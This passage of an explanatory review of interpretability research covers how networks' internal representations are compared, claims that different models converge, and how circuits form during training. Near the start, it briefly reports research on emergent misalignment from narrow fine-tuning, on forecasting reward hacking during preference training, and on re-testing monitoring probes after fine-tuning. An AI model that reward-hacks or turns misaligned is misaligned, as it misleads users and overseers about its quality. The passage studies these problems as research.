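| Triplet loss | yes | 85.3% | 7,365 | 82.0% | 41,413 |
| SimCLR | no | 83.5% | 4,297 | 75.7% | 8,080 |
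| MoCo | no | 66.4% | 8,731 | 70.9% | 35,996 |
| BYOL | no | 67.7% | 3,730 | 76.4% | 20,946 |

Muthivhi and van Zyl conclude that self-supervised networks reach comparable accuracy with far fewer regions. This is true of SimCLR compared with the classifier, but the classifier is also more accurate and may need some of its extra regions for that. It is fairer to compare SimCLR with another labelled method, which had about 7,200 regions when its accuracy on digits was close to SimCLR's. That is more regions than SimCLR had, but less than twice as many. MoCo fits the conclusion badly, since on digits it had more regions than the triplet method and much lower accuracy. Training with labels probably does lead networks to divide the inputs more finely, but the number of regions also depends on which labelled or self-supervised method is used.

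### One model before and after fine-tuning

A fine-tuned language model begins as an exact copy of the original, so each neuron initially matches the one in the same position in the original. Researchers can run both models on the same text and subtract one model's activations from the other's, in addition to computing similarity scores such as centered kernel alignment (CKA).

The size of the difference in hidden activations can be a poor guide to how far the behaviour has changed. The earlier edits to A and B, which made both networks compute inclusive or, changed the same single answer in each. In A, the edit changes an output weight, so the hidden activations stay exactly as they were and the CKA between the old and new hidden layers is 1. In B, the edit changes a weight in the hidden layer, and CKA falls to 0.70. The scores reflect how far along the network each edit was made.

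Some comparisons of language models have helped researchers predict how a fine-tuned model will behave. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Barez and colleagues report that this can be predicted from features in a model's activations that track its persona, roughly the kind of character its replies express. They also cite 2026 work in which signals available before fine-tuning predicted how well-behaved the model would be afterwards. In such cases, the outcome depends partly on what the original model already encoded, which someone looking only for newly created features could miss.

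In reinforcement learning, a model tries out responses and training strengthens those that earn a high score. Barez and colleagues describe a 2026 study that compared successive copies of models during this kind of training on human preferences. The study distinguished reward hacking, in which the score rises while the quality that users see falls, from collapse, in which both fall. A statistical model could forecast reward hacking fairly well (0.82 on a scale where 0.5 is chance) from signs such as how varied the outputs were and how far the trained model had drifted from its starting point. These signs are useful warnings, but they don't identify which features or circuits reinforcement learning had changed.

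A mechanism found in a model may work differently after fine-tuning. A company that monitors a model with a probe therefore has to test the probe again on the fine-tuned version, even if the two models' representations look similar overall.

### The same skull from two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary training can produce a network that gives a correct output but has disordered internals, and that this disorder may limit what the network can learn next. The comparisons so far have shown networks with different internal arrangements, but none that was clearly badly organised.

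Their example comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A small network drew each picture by turning the coordinates of a pixel into a colour. Users saw 15 pictures at a time and chose which to breed from, and a program altered the chosen networks to produce the next set. Users didn't need a goal, but over many generations they found thousands of recognisable pictures, including a skull.

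Kumar and colleagues converted the skull network into ordinary layers, then trained a copy of that architecture from random weights to draw the same skull. The two pictures look identical. The networks' only inputs are coordinates, so each picture shows a network's response to every input it can receive, and researchers can also print each hidden neuron's activations as a picture.

In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and the mouth. Changing one weight could open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, no layer before the output is symmetric, and the neurons form a patchwork of fine patterns that look nothing like a skull. Changing any of its weights distorted the picture without any recognisable theme.

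Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation *fractured*, because it stores one regularity in several unconnected places, and *entangled*, because things that should vary separately affect one another. Their ideal, a *unified factored* representation, stores each regularity once and keeps separate things separate. Network B is slightly fractured. It outputs the distance between its inputs, but uses one neuron when the first input is larger and another when the second is. If someone doubled the required outputs and trained B only on cases where the first input is larger, the second neuron would be inactive and its weights would not change. B could then output 2 at (1, 0) and still output 1 at (0, 1).

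The disorder in the trained network remained when the researchers looked along principal components instead of its neurons, and when they moved along random directions in the space of weights. They found the same contrast for two other pictures.

The cause of the difference between the two networks is much less clear. The bred network grew from simpler ones, and people chose which to keep based on whether they could vary them in interesting ways. The other network had one fixed target and a full-sized architecture from the start. Any of these factors could be responsible, and Kumar and colleagues say they aren't blaming gradient-based training as such.

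The case for extending the argument from a network that draws a skull to language models is weaker still. The paper's example is GPT-3, which correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but gave ten as the total of three chickens, two ducks and four geese. We might expect this if the model added stationery and poultry in different ways. But each question was tried only three times, on a model from 2020, and the answers alone can't show what happened inside it. The small network that adds on a clock face is also a counterexample, because ordinary training produced it and its internals are orderly enough for people to replace most of its neurons with formulas.

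Later studies have mostly tried to determine when the claim holds. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent can find well-organised solutions to the Picbreeder task, but only for a narrow range of depths and numbers of connections. If so, the disorder depends partly on the architecture.

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, deliberately tried to make networks more regular inside. They trained an autoencoder to compress the main network's activation patterns, and penalised the main network when its patterns were hard to compress. Networks trained this way to draw a butterfly were visibly more regular inside. The researchers then trained transformers on division modulo 97, a task on which networks often memorise their examples long before they can answer new questions. With the penalty, the typical transformer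 reached 99% accuracy on new questions in about a twelfth of the training steps, not counting the work of training the autoencoder. The ordinary transformers also had highly regular patterns by the time they reached that accuracy, so on this task the penalty seems to have sped up something that ordinary training does anyway.

In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), Lehman and Stanley tested whether the organisation matters for later learning. Both were among the researchers who made the original claim, and both worked on the butterfly study. They built networks by hand to compute |x|, the size of a number without its sign, so that one weight sets the slope on both sides of zero. They trained other networks in the ordinary way to compute the same function. Then they repeatedly fine-tuned both kinds on positive numbers only, towards a new slope and back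 to the old one, and checked the answers for negative numbers. The hand-built networks forgot substantially less. Bred picture networks had a similar advantage over trained ones.

That is the most direct evidence so far that two networks with equally good outputs can differ in a way that matters. However, fine-tuning also broke the hand-built networks when the new slope was too far from the old one. Whether a representation is well organised also depends on the next task. Between −1 and 1, |x| is also one piece of a repeating zigzag, and a network organised around the zigzag would be just as orderly but would make different changes easy. If the next task required different slopes for positive and negative numbers, the shared weight would make it harder to learn.

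Sheppard and colleagues also respond to Cammarata's argument that neurons are easier to read than people had thought. They say that even if he is right, describing a representation is different from judging whether it is a good one. For example, a person can say exactly what each of B's neurons detects, but B's representation still isn't good, because it stores one slope in two places.

### From geometry to computation

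All these scores measure how activations are arranged, regardless of how later layers use them. We can therefore make CKA misleadingly high without changing a network's outputs. If we give A two extra hidden neurons that compute ten times the activations of B's hidden neurons, and set their outgoing weights to 0, its CKA with B rises from 0.04 to above 0.99.

*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the general problem that two representations can be equivalent on everything we observe and still respond differently to interventions. It uses Kumar and colleagues' claim as an example.

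Some comparisons reveal more about how networks compute their outputs. Barez and colleagues describe a 2023 proposal to call two networks mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave their outputs unchanged. By this definition, A and B are dissimilar. Raising one input by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 never affects A's output, because the sum stays the same, but it usually affects B's. Raising both inputs by 0.1 usually affects A's output but never affects B's, because the difference stays the same.

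The same proposal includes the conjecture that two trained networks must be mechanistically dissimilar if performance gets worse along the straight path between their weights, however we reorder one network's neurons. The network halfway between A and B is r(x₁) − 0.5r(x₂ − 0.5), which outputs −0.25 at (0, 1) and 0.75 at (1, 1), where the right answers are 1 and 0. Swapping B's two neurons first doesn't help, since it only exchanges the roles of x₁ and x₂. But a model and its fine-tuned copy may still work differently even if performance doesn't get worse along the path between them.

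## Whether different networks come to the same internal solutions

Finding out how one small network does modular addition took a great deal of manual work. That work is more useful if other networks do it the same way, because otherwise researchers have to start again with every new model. Someone who had worked out that network A depends only on the sum of its inputs would be right to expect the same of C, but not of B.

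*Universality* is the idea that separately trained networks arrive at the same internals. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak version, in which the same algorithms recur even if networks encode them differently, from a strong version, in which the representations themselves approach a shared form. Two networks that add by the Clock procedure but use different frequencies fit only the weak version, because each frequency puts the numbers in a different order around the circle.

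Under strong universality, a probe or a catalogue of features made for one model should work on another with little change. Under weak universality, researchers would know what procedure to look for in the next model but would still have to find it.

### Curve detectors in four vision networks

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made the best-known early statement of the idea in *Zoom In*, where they listed it as one of three "speculative claims" about neural networks. They had found that four image-recognition networks with different architectures (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50) all contained neurons that detect curves. All four also had neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other, which helps to find the edge of an object against a blurred background. Both kinds of neuron also appeared in networks trained on Places365, a collection of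 photographs of places, instead of ImageNet.

It is hard to show that two networks have the same feature, because neurons that detect different things, such as fur and the bodies of dogs, will respond to many of the same photographs. Olah and colleagues therefore tested the curve detectors in InceptionV1 in seven ways. They rotated a curve and found that as one neuron stopped responding, the next started. They also checked that later neurons use the curve detectors to build circles and spirals, and they made a working copy of the detectors by setting weights by hand. A full test of universality would repeat these tests in every network and show that the same pattern of weights connects the same features. They had not done that, and they called their evidence anecdotal.

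Four networks is also a small sample. A feature that forms in 47% of all networks still has a 5% chance of appearing in all four of a set of independent ones. These four were not independent, since they all learned from photographs. Both features are also in the early layers, where one would most expect different networks to form the same features.

Olah and colleagues wrote that if universality holds in its strongest form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features. If it is mostly false, researchers would have to study a handful of important models and hope that these stop changing every year.

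### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed a much broader hypothesis, that as networks become more capable, their representations approach a shared statistical model of reality, whatever their architecture, training data or kind of input. They called it the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's idea of a single reality behind appearances.

The main test in "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared vision models with language models. It gave 1,024 images to a vision model and their captions to a language model, then found the ten nearest neighbours of each image and each caption in the respective model's representations. More capable language models shared more neighbours with the vision models. This is surprising because the vision models were trained only on images and the language models only on text.

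Huh and colleagues' result depended on how they measured similarity. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) point out in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* that Huh and colleagues found only "a very weak trend" with CKA, a score based on all pairs of inputs at once.

### How unrelated networks can look alike

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) reports that two networks with nothing in common would often get a CKA similarity score well above 0.

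CKA depends on how each neuron in one network varies with each neuron in the other. Suppose the networks are unrelated, with d_x and d_y neurons, and that every neuron varies independently with a variance of 1. The true covariance of any two neurons is then 0. Measured on n inputs, though, it comes out slightly above or below 0 by chance, and its square averages 1/(n − 1). There are d_x·d_y pairs of neurons, so the squares add up to an expected total, which Gröger and colleagues call the interaction energy, of

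d_x·d_y/(n − 1)

With 1,024 inputs and 1,024 neurons in each network, this total is about 1,025. CKA divides it by the corresponding total within each network, which is about 2,050, so the two unrelated networks score about 0.50. With 4,096 neurons each, they score about 0.80. Wider models therefore look more alike even if they share nothing, and more capable models are usually wider.

Comparing networks by their shared nearest neighbours almost entirely avoids this problem. If two networks are unrelated, each of an input's k nearest neighbours in one network has a k/(n − 1) chance of also being among its k nearest neighbours in the other, where n is the number of inputs. For k = 10 and n = 1,024, that chance is about 0.01, however wide the networks are.

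Depth inflates the scores further. Researchers don't know in advance which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another, so they usually compare every pair of layers and report the highest score. Deeper models have more pairs, which makes a high score by chance more likely. For example, a model with 24 layers and one with 32 have 768 pairs. If each pair has a 5% chance of passing some threshold by luck, about 38 will pass on average.

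### Shuffling as a fair zero

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling. They pair each input in one network with a randomly chosen input in the other, compute the score, and repeat this many times, typically 200. The threshold is the score that only 5% of shuffles exceed. The corrected score is

(score − threshold)/(1 − threshold)

or 0 if the original score is below the threshold. For example, a score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20. When researchers report the best of many layer pairs, they have to repeat the whole search for every shuffle, because correcting each pair separately and then taking the best still inflates the result.

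The exclusive-or networks are small enough for us to try every shuffle. Pairing the four inputs of A and B in all 24 possible ways gives CKA scores between 0.04 and 0.92, with an average of 0.48. Their actual score, 0.04, is the lowest of these. A and C had a CKA of 0.92, but one shuffle in six scores as high. With only four inputs, the test therefore can't distinguish A and C from two unrelated networks, although their formulas show that both depend on the same sum. So a corrected score of 0 is a lack of evidence for similarity, which is weaker than evidence that there is none.

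### Neighbours without distances

Gröger and colleagues then repeated the comparison of vision and language models, using 204 pairs. For each measure, they calculated how closely the similarity scores followed the capability of the language model:

| Measure | Correlation before correction | Correlation after correction |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance (the mismatch left after rotating one set of points onto the other) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
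| Shared nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The models increasingly placed the same inputs near each other, but not at matching distances. A version of CKA restricted to short distances showed no agreement after correction. Language models and models trained on video gave the same pattern, provided the video model was large enough.

Gröger and colleagues propose replacing the Platonic hypothesis with an *Aristotelian* hypothesis, named after Aristotle's writing on relations, that networks approach shared local neighbourhoods. This claim is weaker, because two networks that agree on all distances must also agree on neighbours, but not the other way round. I think these figures alone don't rule out some convergence in the overall arrangement, since a correlation of 0.45 is still positive.

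Bangachev and colleagues suggest how two networks can give an object the same nearest neighbours even when the distances differ. In their explanation, a network represents an object as a sum of directions, one for each of its attributes, and different networks use the same attributes but weight them differently. Suppose a dog is an animal and a pet, a wolf is an animal and wild, and a car is a vehicle and made of metal, with all the directions at right angles. In a network that gives every attribute a weight of 1, the squared distance from dog to wolf is 2 and from dog to car is 4. In a network that instead gives "pet" and "wild" weights of 0.5, the squared distances are 0.5 and 3.25. The wolf is the dog's nearest neighbour in both networks, but the squared distance to the car is twice the squared distance to the wolf in the first and 6.5 times in the second.

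Some of their evidence supports this. Features from sparse autoencoders often matched better across models than the activations they came from. Language models and text-embedding models also agreed more about common words than about rare ones, as one would expect if each network's errors about a word's attributes shrink as it sees more examples.

They also doubt that chance fully explains why wider models score higher. Real activations are far from random, and the directions for different attributes can overlap less in a wider layer, which would make the networks' representations actually more alike. Shuffling can't measure how much of the extra similarity comes from this.

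### Two replies from autumn 2026

Shared neighbours and CKA differ in two ways. Shared neighbours are local and ignore the size of distances, whereas CKA covers all pairs of inputs and depends on that size. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) argued that Gröger and colleagues had chosen the wrong difference as their explanation.

To separate the two, they needed a measure that covers all the inputs but ignores the size of distances. They used the minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that connects every input to every other, directly or through other inputs. With n inputs, the tree has n − 1 links, and the score is the share of links that two networks have in common. After the shuffling correction, this score still rose with capability. You et al. concluded that networks converge on the overall structure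 of relations and on local neighbourhoods, but not on distances.

They tested distance by giving each shared link a weight that falls as the two networks disagree about its length:

weight = exp(−|log(length in one/length in the other)|/τ)

A smaller τ makes the test stricter, and the rise with capability flattened as τ shrank. But the strictest settings heavily penalise even small differences. If the lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 at τ = 1 and 0.00007 at τ = 0.01. A flat trend at τ = 0.01 shows that the networks don't agree almost exactly, and few people would have expected them to.

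In October, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) objected to both studies in *From Plato to Aristotle*. The spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In the vision and language models they tested, these made up about 88% of the links that two networks shared, so the tree mostly repeats the local measure. The networks shared more of the remaining links than chance would explain, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this overlap grows with model size.

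Their objection to Gröger and colleagues is that the correction for picking the best layer can itself remove the global trend. They give an exact formula for the average CKA of two networks after shuffling:

√(P₁ × P₂)/(n − 1)

P₁ and P₂ are the participation ratios, which estimate how many directions each layer's activations spread over. For A and B, the formula gives √(1.15 × 1.80)/3, the average of 0.48 found above. The chance level depends on these ratios, so it differs from layer to layer. When researchers search all layers in every shuffle, the layers with the highest chance level set the threshold, and these may not be the layers where the two models match best.

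In an invented example, a small model has a best score of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.10, while a large model has a best score of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.30. The corrected scores are 0.22 for the small model and 0.14 for the large one, so the order reverses. If the layer that scored 0.40 in the large model had a threshold of only 0.15, that layer's corrected score would be 0.29, and the large model would still be ahead.

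Shi and colleagues measured how the scores changed with size in four families of language models. A trend of 1 means that CKA always rises with size, and −1 that it always falls:

| Family | Best-layer CKA before correction | Best-layer CKA after correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they fixed the layer in advance, either halfway through the model or at the end, the corrected trend kept its original direction in all four families, which supports their argument. Their result for LLaMA-1 fits less well. There they corrected each pair of layers separately before picking the best pair, and expected the trend to keep its direction, but it reversed again, to −0.88. That family has only three model sizes, which can occur in just six orders, so even a perfect trend is weak evidence.

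Preprocessing mattered as much as calibration. Huh and colleagues had limited extreme activations before comparing models. With that limit, and with the chance level subtracted, the trends at the middle layer of BLOOMZ were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for shared neighbours. Without the limit, they were −1.00 and −0.92. So even the neighbour trend, which survived the shuffling correction, can reverse because of a preprocessing choice that few readers would notice.

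A vision model and a language model also share few nearest neighbours. The typical pair shared 9.1% of their ten nearest neighbours with 256 images and 0.85% with 16,384. Chance would give 3.9% and 0.06%, so the overlap fell while its ratio to chance rose from about 2 to about 14. The overlap fell partly because the test became stricter, since the ten nearest of 16,384 images are much closer together than the ten nearest of 256. For pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their random seed, the proportion shared barely changed with the number of images.

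It seems safe to conclude that capable vision and language models share more nearest neighbours than unrelated models would. The overlap probably grows with capability, though this depends on preprocessing. It is still unclear whether the overall arrangement of their representations converges.

### More alike before training

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 14 language models on 800 questions and found that the trained versions were less alike than versions with random weights. The average CKA, a measure of how similar two networks' internal representations are, was 0.612 for the trained versions and 0.864 for the random ones. If training drew networks towards a common picture of reality, we would expect the trained versions to be more alike.

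These are raw scores, and the chance level for 800 inputs could differ between trained and untrained networks. Usama and Chang also report averages of 0.83 to 0.90 for trained models elsewhere in the study, so the figure of 0.612 depends on what they compared. But the shared-neighbour score also fell, from 0.592 without training to 0.435 with it. With five neighbours per input, chance would give 0.006 in both cases, so width can't explain the difference.

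Two untrained transformers with random weights will both tend to represent similar texts similarly if they receive the same texts. A shuffled baseline doesn't account for this similarity, because shuffling breaks the match between the two networks' inputs. Researchers therefore need both shuffled inputs, to show what unrelated representations would score, and untrained networks, to show what architecture and input alone would produce. Research on sparse autoencoders needed the untrained control for the same reason, since they found plausible features in random transformers.

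This result is a bigger problem for claims about language models that read the same text than for the original comparison of images with captions. A random vision model and a random language model would receive very different inputs, so they would have little similarity to preserve.

Usama and Chang also compared trained models at different depths. CKA averaged 0.875 in the early layers, up to the point where a probe could first tell whether the model would answer correctly, and 0.274 in the later layers. They infer that findings about how models read their input should transfer between models, but that findings about how models reason probably won't. However, the early layers may be similar mainly because the models share an architecture, and the later layers may differ partly because they prepare scores for different vocabularies. Neither average directly measures whether a circuit recurs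 across models.

CKA was higher on questions that most models got wrong (0.897) than on those that most got right (0.830), which fits poorly with the idea of convergence towards reality. Mathematics was the exception, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, so models that succeed at it have to work alike. They proposed this after seeing the results and acknowledge that it needs an independent test.

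Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, studied whether training makes networks more alike when they start from different inputs. They trained several copies of one transformer to predict what happens next in simulated environments, such as a maze or a table with a rope on it. Each copy received its images through a different pre-trained vision network with fixed weights. As training went on, the copies that used vision transformers mostly came to share more neighbours with a reference copy. The copy that used ResNet, an older kind of vision network, stayed far from the reference.

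Architecture may limit convergence, as Li and colleagues conclude, but the ResNet version also performed worst in four of the five environments and may have differed for that reason. The researchers also joined the early layers of one copy to the later layers of another through a small trained adapter, and several of these hybrids still planned well. The adapter's training may account for some of this compatibility.

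### Which circuits recur

Two networks can share neighbours and still compute differently, so evidence about representations doesn't settle whether circuits recur. Barez and colleagues judge that weak universality has better support than strong universality, because similar attention patterns, features and circuits have turned up in many models, tasks and sizes. The record is mixed once we ask what exactly varied:

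| Finding | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Curve detectors | Architecture and photographs | Present in every network that Olah and colleagues examined closely |
| Circles for modular addition | Width and strength of attention | Present in about a third of the one-layer networks that Zhong and colleagues trained |
| Ability to repeat a pattern | Random seed and size | All ten runs succeeded at each of the two largest sizes, but some smaller ones never did |
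| Features from a sparse autoencoder | Random seed of the autoencoder | Some features changed, although the network was the same |
| An attention component on which many answers depend | Model family | Removing one component changed up to 63% of answers in one model, but at most 20% in two others |

The last row comes from Usama and Chang, who tested six models on 30 questions each. They attribute the difference to the type of attention, but the models also differ in size, data and developer.

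These results suggest that networks most often learn the same solution when a task has few good ones. Almost any network that recognises objects has to detect curved outlines. Modular addition is a simple task, but it has several good solutions, and small changes in architecture determine which one a network learns.

How researchers search also affects which circuits appear to recur. Someone who looks for a known circuit in a new model may find it, but will miss an unknown circuit that does the same job. Counting how often known circuits turn up is therefore likely to make networks seem more alike than they are.

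Two networks trained the same way may differ internally for a reason that has little to do with the task. Stretching a hidden representation and shrinking the output weights to match leaves the outputs unchanged, so the training examples don't determine which version a network learns. Shi and colleagues trained pairs of simple linear autoencoders. With plain gradient descent, none of 48 pairs agreed on neighbours or distances at any training set size, because each network kept the stretch from its random starting weights. With weight decay, which penalises large weights, pairs agreed reliably from 4,096 examples upwards.

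Here, weight decay, a routine training setting, determined whether a finding about one run would hold for the next. Ordinary networks may be less sensitive to it. When Shi and colleagues trained image networks on 250,000 pictures, all 96 pairs of networks agreed on neighbours even without weight decay, which the researchers had not predicted.

Some findings turn out to be wrong about the network they came from, before anyone tests them on another. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that neuron 4e:55 was *not* responding to something that cats and cars have in common. Cammarata, a co-author, now disputes this. If he is right, people who looked for similar neurons in other models were looking for the wrong thing, and would have done better to examine the first network closely again.

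### Adding up the evidence

Researchers are more likely to publish when they find a circuit than when they don't. Suppose 20 teams look for the same circuit, each in a different model, and only the six that find it write papers. A reader sees six successes in six attempts, although the real rate is 30%. To correct for this, readers need to know how many models, prompts and candidate circuits the researchers tried. Lindsey and colleagues, for example, reported that they found their diagrams satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

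In their study of representations, Shi and colleagues recorded their predictions and the rules for judging them before running many of their experiments, then listed every outcome, including the failures. For instance, they predicted that calibration would weaken the CKA trend in the Pythia family, and reported that it did not. This practice, called preregistration, suits research on circuits well because researchers can write down which removals should destroy a behaviour and which should leave it intact before they examine the next model.

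The number of comparisons is also a poor guide to the amount of evidence. The 204 pairs in the study by Gröger and colleagues come from 17 vision models and 12 language models, and the language models belong to three families. The 91 pairs that Usama and Chang averaged come from 14 models. One unusual model affects every pair it belongs to, so an error margin that treats the pairs as independent observations will be too narrow. As with benchmark scores, models from the same family add less information than the same number of unrelated models would.

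What counts as one observation depends on the question. Suppose researchers look for a circuit in ten training runs from each of three model families, and find it in every run of two families and in none of the third. Pooling all 30 runs gives a rate of 67%, with a 95% interval from about 47% to 83%. But the runs within each family all had the same result, so for predicting whether a fourth family will have the circuit, the evidence is two successes in three, with an interval from about 9% to 99%. Narrowing that interval would take more families trained on substantially different text, not more seeds within each family.

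Different models may contain the same circuit because they all learned from the same Internet. If so, the next model trained on the same Internet will probably contain it too, but there is little reason to think that the circuit reflects reality or that any capable network would need it. To test whether shared data is the cause, researchers would have to train the same architecture on different data, and different architectures on the same data.

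Interpretability research has no settled rules for any of this. Barez and colleagues cite several 2026 papers, by Lee, Orgad, Biderman and their colleagues, among recent calls for higher scientific standards, such as falsifiable and reproducible claims. A claim that a circuit recurs is falsifiable only if researchers state in advance what would count as not finding it. Otherwise, they can call anything roughly similar in the next model the same circuit, and if they find nothing, they can say they didn't search well enough.

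## Records of how a network learned

Two training runs can end with the same circuit even if it formed early in one and late in the other, or developed from different examples. The finished weights don't show this history, so researchers study it using checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved partway through training. Lillicrap and Kording recommended studying the recipe for a network, and checkpoints show what that recipe had produced by the time each one was saved.

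### Dating a behaviour and its mechanism

Researchers choose one score for a behaviour, such as accuracy on a task, and another for the mechanism they think produces it. They compute both scores at every checkpoint. If the mechanism appears only after the behaviour, something else must have produced the behaviour at first. If the mechanism appears earlier or at the same time, it may still be the cause.

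The dates of changes during training can't be more precise than the spacing of the checkpoints. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) studied *attention heads*, the parallel components of a transformer's attention, at ten checkpoints from each of three open language models. Some heads become attention sinks, which direct most of their attention to the first token of a text, whatever it is. In one model, OLMo 1B, the share of heads that were sinks rose from 7% to 70% between two neighbouring checkpoints, which Xu calls a sharp transition. But the model processed 147 billion tokens between those checkpoints, so the sinks could have spread steadily over the whole interval.

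Checkpoints also can't show exactly when a feature formed if it was already present in the earliest one. In another model, OLMoE, Xu dates the heads that copy repeated patterns to 20 billion tokens of training. That is the first checkpoint OLMoE's developers released, so the heads could have formed at any time before it.

### A network that memorises first

The small transformer that adds on a clock face learned in two stages. Nanda and colleagues trained it for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training examples. It soon gave the right answer for every pair of numbers it was trained on, but still failed on most others. Its accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 epochs. Power and colleagues first reported this kind of delayed generalisation, known as *grokking*, in 2022.

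From the test scores alone, it would seem that the network learned nothing useful for thousands of epochs and then suddenly found the solution. But Nanda and colleagues knew that the finished network used five frequencies, so they could check how much earlier versions relied on them. They defined two *progress measures*, internal quantities that change gradually before the behaviour does:

- *Restricted loss* is the loss after removing everything except the five frequencies from the network's scores. It measures how well the clock procedure works by itself.
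- *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs after removing only the five frequencies. It measures how well the network does without the clock procedure, which mostly means from memory.

| Epochs | Loss on training pairs | Loss on new pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high | falls |
| 1,400–9,400 | stays low | stays high | starts to fall | rises |
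| 9,400–14,000 | stays low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

The network's behaviour hardly changes during the 8,000 epochs of the middle phase, but the rising excluded loss shows that it increasingly uses the clock procedure for pairs it had already memorised. The test score jumps in the last phase, when the network has largely learned the procedure and is losing its memorised answers.

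Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, the penalty on large weights. Memorising about 3,800 separate pairs takes larger weights than using the same few waves for all of them, so once both methods give the right answers, the penalty favours the waves. Experiments support this explanation, since the network took much longer to generalise with less weight decay and never did without any such penalty. According to Barez and colleagues, Varma and colleagues used a similar account in 2023 to predict a previously unseen effect, that a network which had generalised would go back to memorising if its training continued on too few examples. Their experiments confirmed the prediction, which is better evidence than an explanation of a curve that researchers had already seen.

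The progress measures depend on hindsight, because nobody would have known at epoch 5,000 which five frequencies to track. Nanda and colleagues also say they can't predict when the jump will happen. The delay disappears if the network has enough training data. Language models learn from far more data and make fewer passes through it. Barez and colleagues note that nobody has shown that the quantitative findings about grokking carry over to language models.

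### Measuring complexity without knowing the mechanism

The *local learning coefficient* can track changes during training without any prior knowledge of the finished mechanism. It measures how precisely a network's weights have to be set. Suppose we collect all the nearby settings of the weights that raise the loss by less than a small amount ε, and call the volume they fill V(ε). As ε shrinks, the volume shrinks roughly as

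V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ

where c is a constant and λ is the coefficient. (The full formula also has a factor that changes slowly with ε.)

If a network has two weights, and moving them by u and v raises the loss by u² + v², the settings that raise the loss by at most ε form a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. If the second weight has no effect, the loss rises by only u², and those settings form a strip of width 2√ε, so λ is ½. Dividing ε by 100 divides the disc's area by 100 but the strip's by only 10. In simple cases like these, λ is half the number of weights that affect the loss, so a lower λ means a simpler solution.

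A real network has too many weights for researchers to measure this volume directly. Instead, they make many small random changes to the weights, staying near the trained values, and estimate λ from how much the loss rises.

Barez and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Wang and colleagues computed the coefficient separately for each attention head of a two-layer transformer throughout training. Heads that developed similar functions had similar curves. Heads with high values tended to have memorised many common sequences of tokens, and those with low values followed simple rules such as matching brackets. The method also helped the researchers find a circuit for common sequences that nobody had described before.

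A change in λ shows that the network has become simpler or more complex, but researchers still need other methods to find out what it learned. The version for single heads takes a lot of computation and has so far worked only on toy models. As with the progress measures, researchers have matched changes in λ to events they already knew about, but have not yet used λ to predict one.

### Heads that continue repeated patterns

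An *induction head* is an attention head that helps a model continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. Suppose the name "Dursleys" consists of the tokens "D", "urs" and "leys", and the model has just read "urs" for the second time. Two heads in different layers work together:

1. The first head has already copied information about each token to the position after it, so the position of the earlier "leys" also encodes that "urs" came before.
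2. The second head, the induction head, searches for a position that follows an earlier "urs". It finds "leys" and raises the probability that "leys" comes next.

This works for any pair of tokens, including random ones, so researchers test for induction heads with random sequences that repeat.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied 34 transformers as they trained. They measured *in-context learning*, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text, by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token than at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this gap grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed about the same. A gap of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the right token 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th (e^0.4). Induction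 heads, which combine attention heads from two different layers, formed in the same period. Models with one layer can't combine heads like this, and they developed neither induction heads nor the larger gap.

The models' errors also fit the explanation. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, they got better at predicting the end of "Dursleys" during this phase, but worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

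Olsson and colleagues pointed out several weaknesses in this evidence. They had only 15 checkpoints for the large models. Something else might have caused both changes, such as the model learning to pass results from one layer to the next. The mechanism behind the score could also have changed after the phase change, even though the score stayed constant.

Later work makes the phase change look less like a single event. Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 study of small models in which many heads gradually became more like induction heads and together produced the sudden improvement. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) notes that it is still unclear when and why these heads form in models trained on ordinary text.

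### Changing the course of training

Researchers can test whether one development causes another by changing the training. Some start several runs from the same checkpoint and vary one factor. Barez and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment in which poor data early in training did permanent damage, but the same data later did not. Nobody could have discovered this from the checkpoints of a single normal run.

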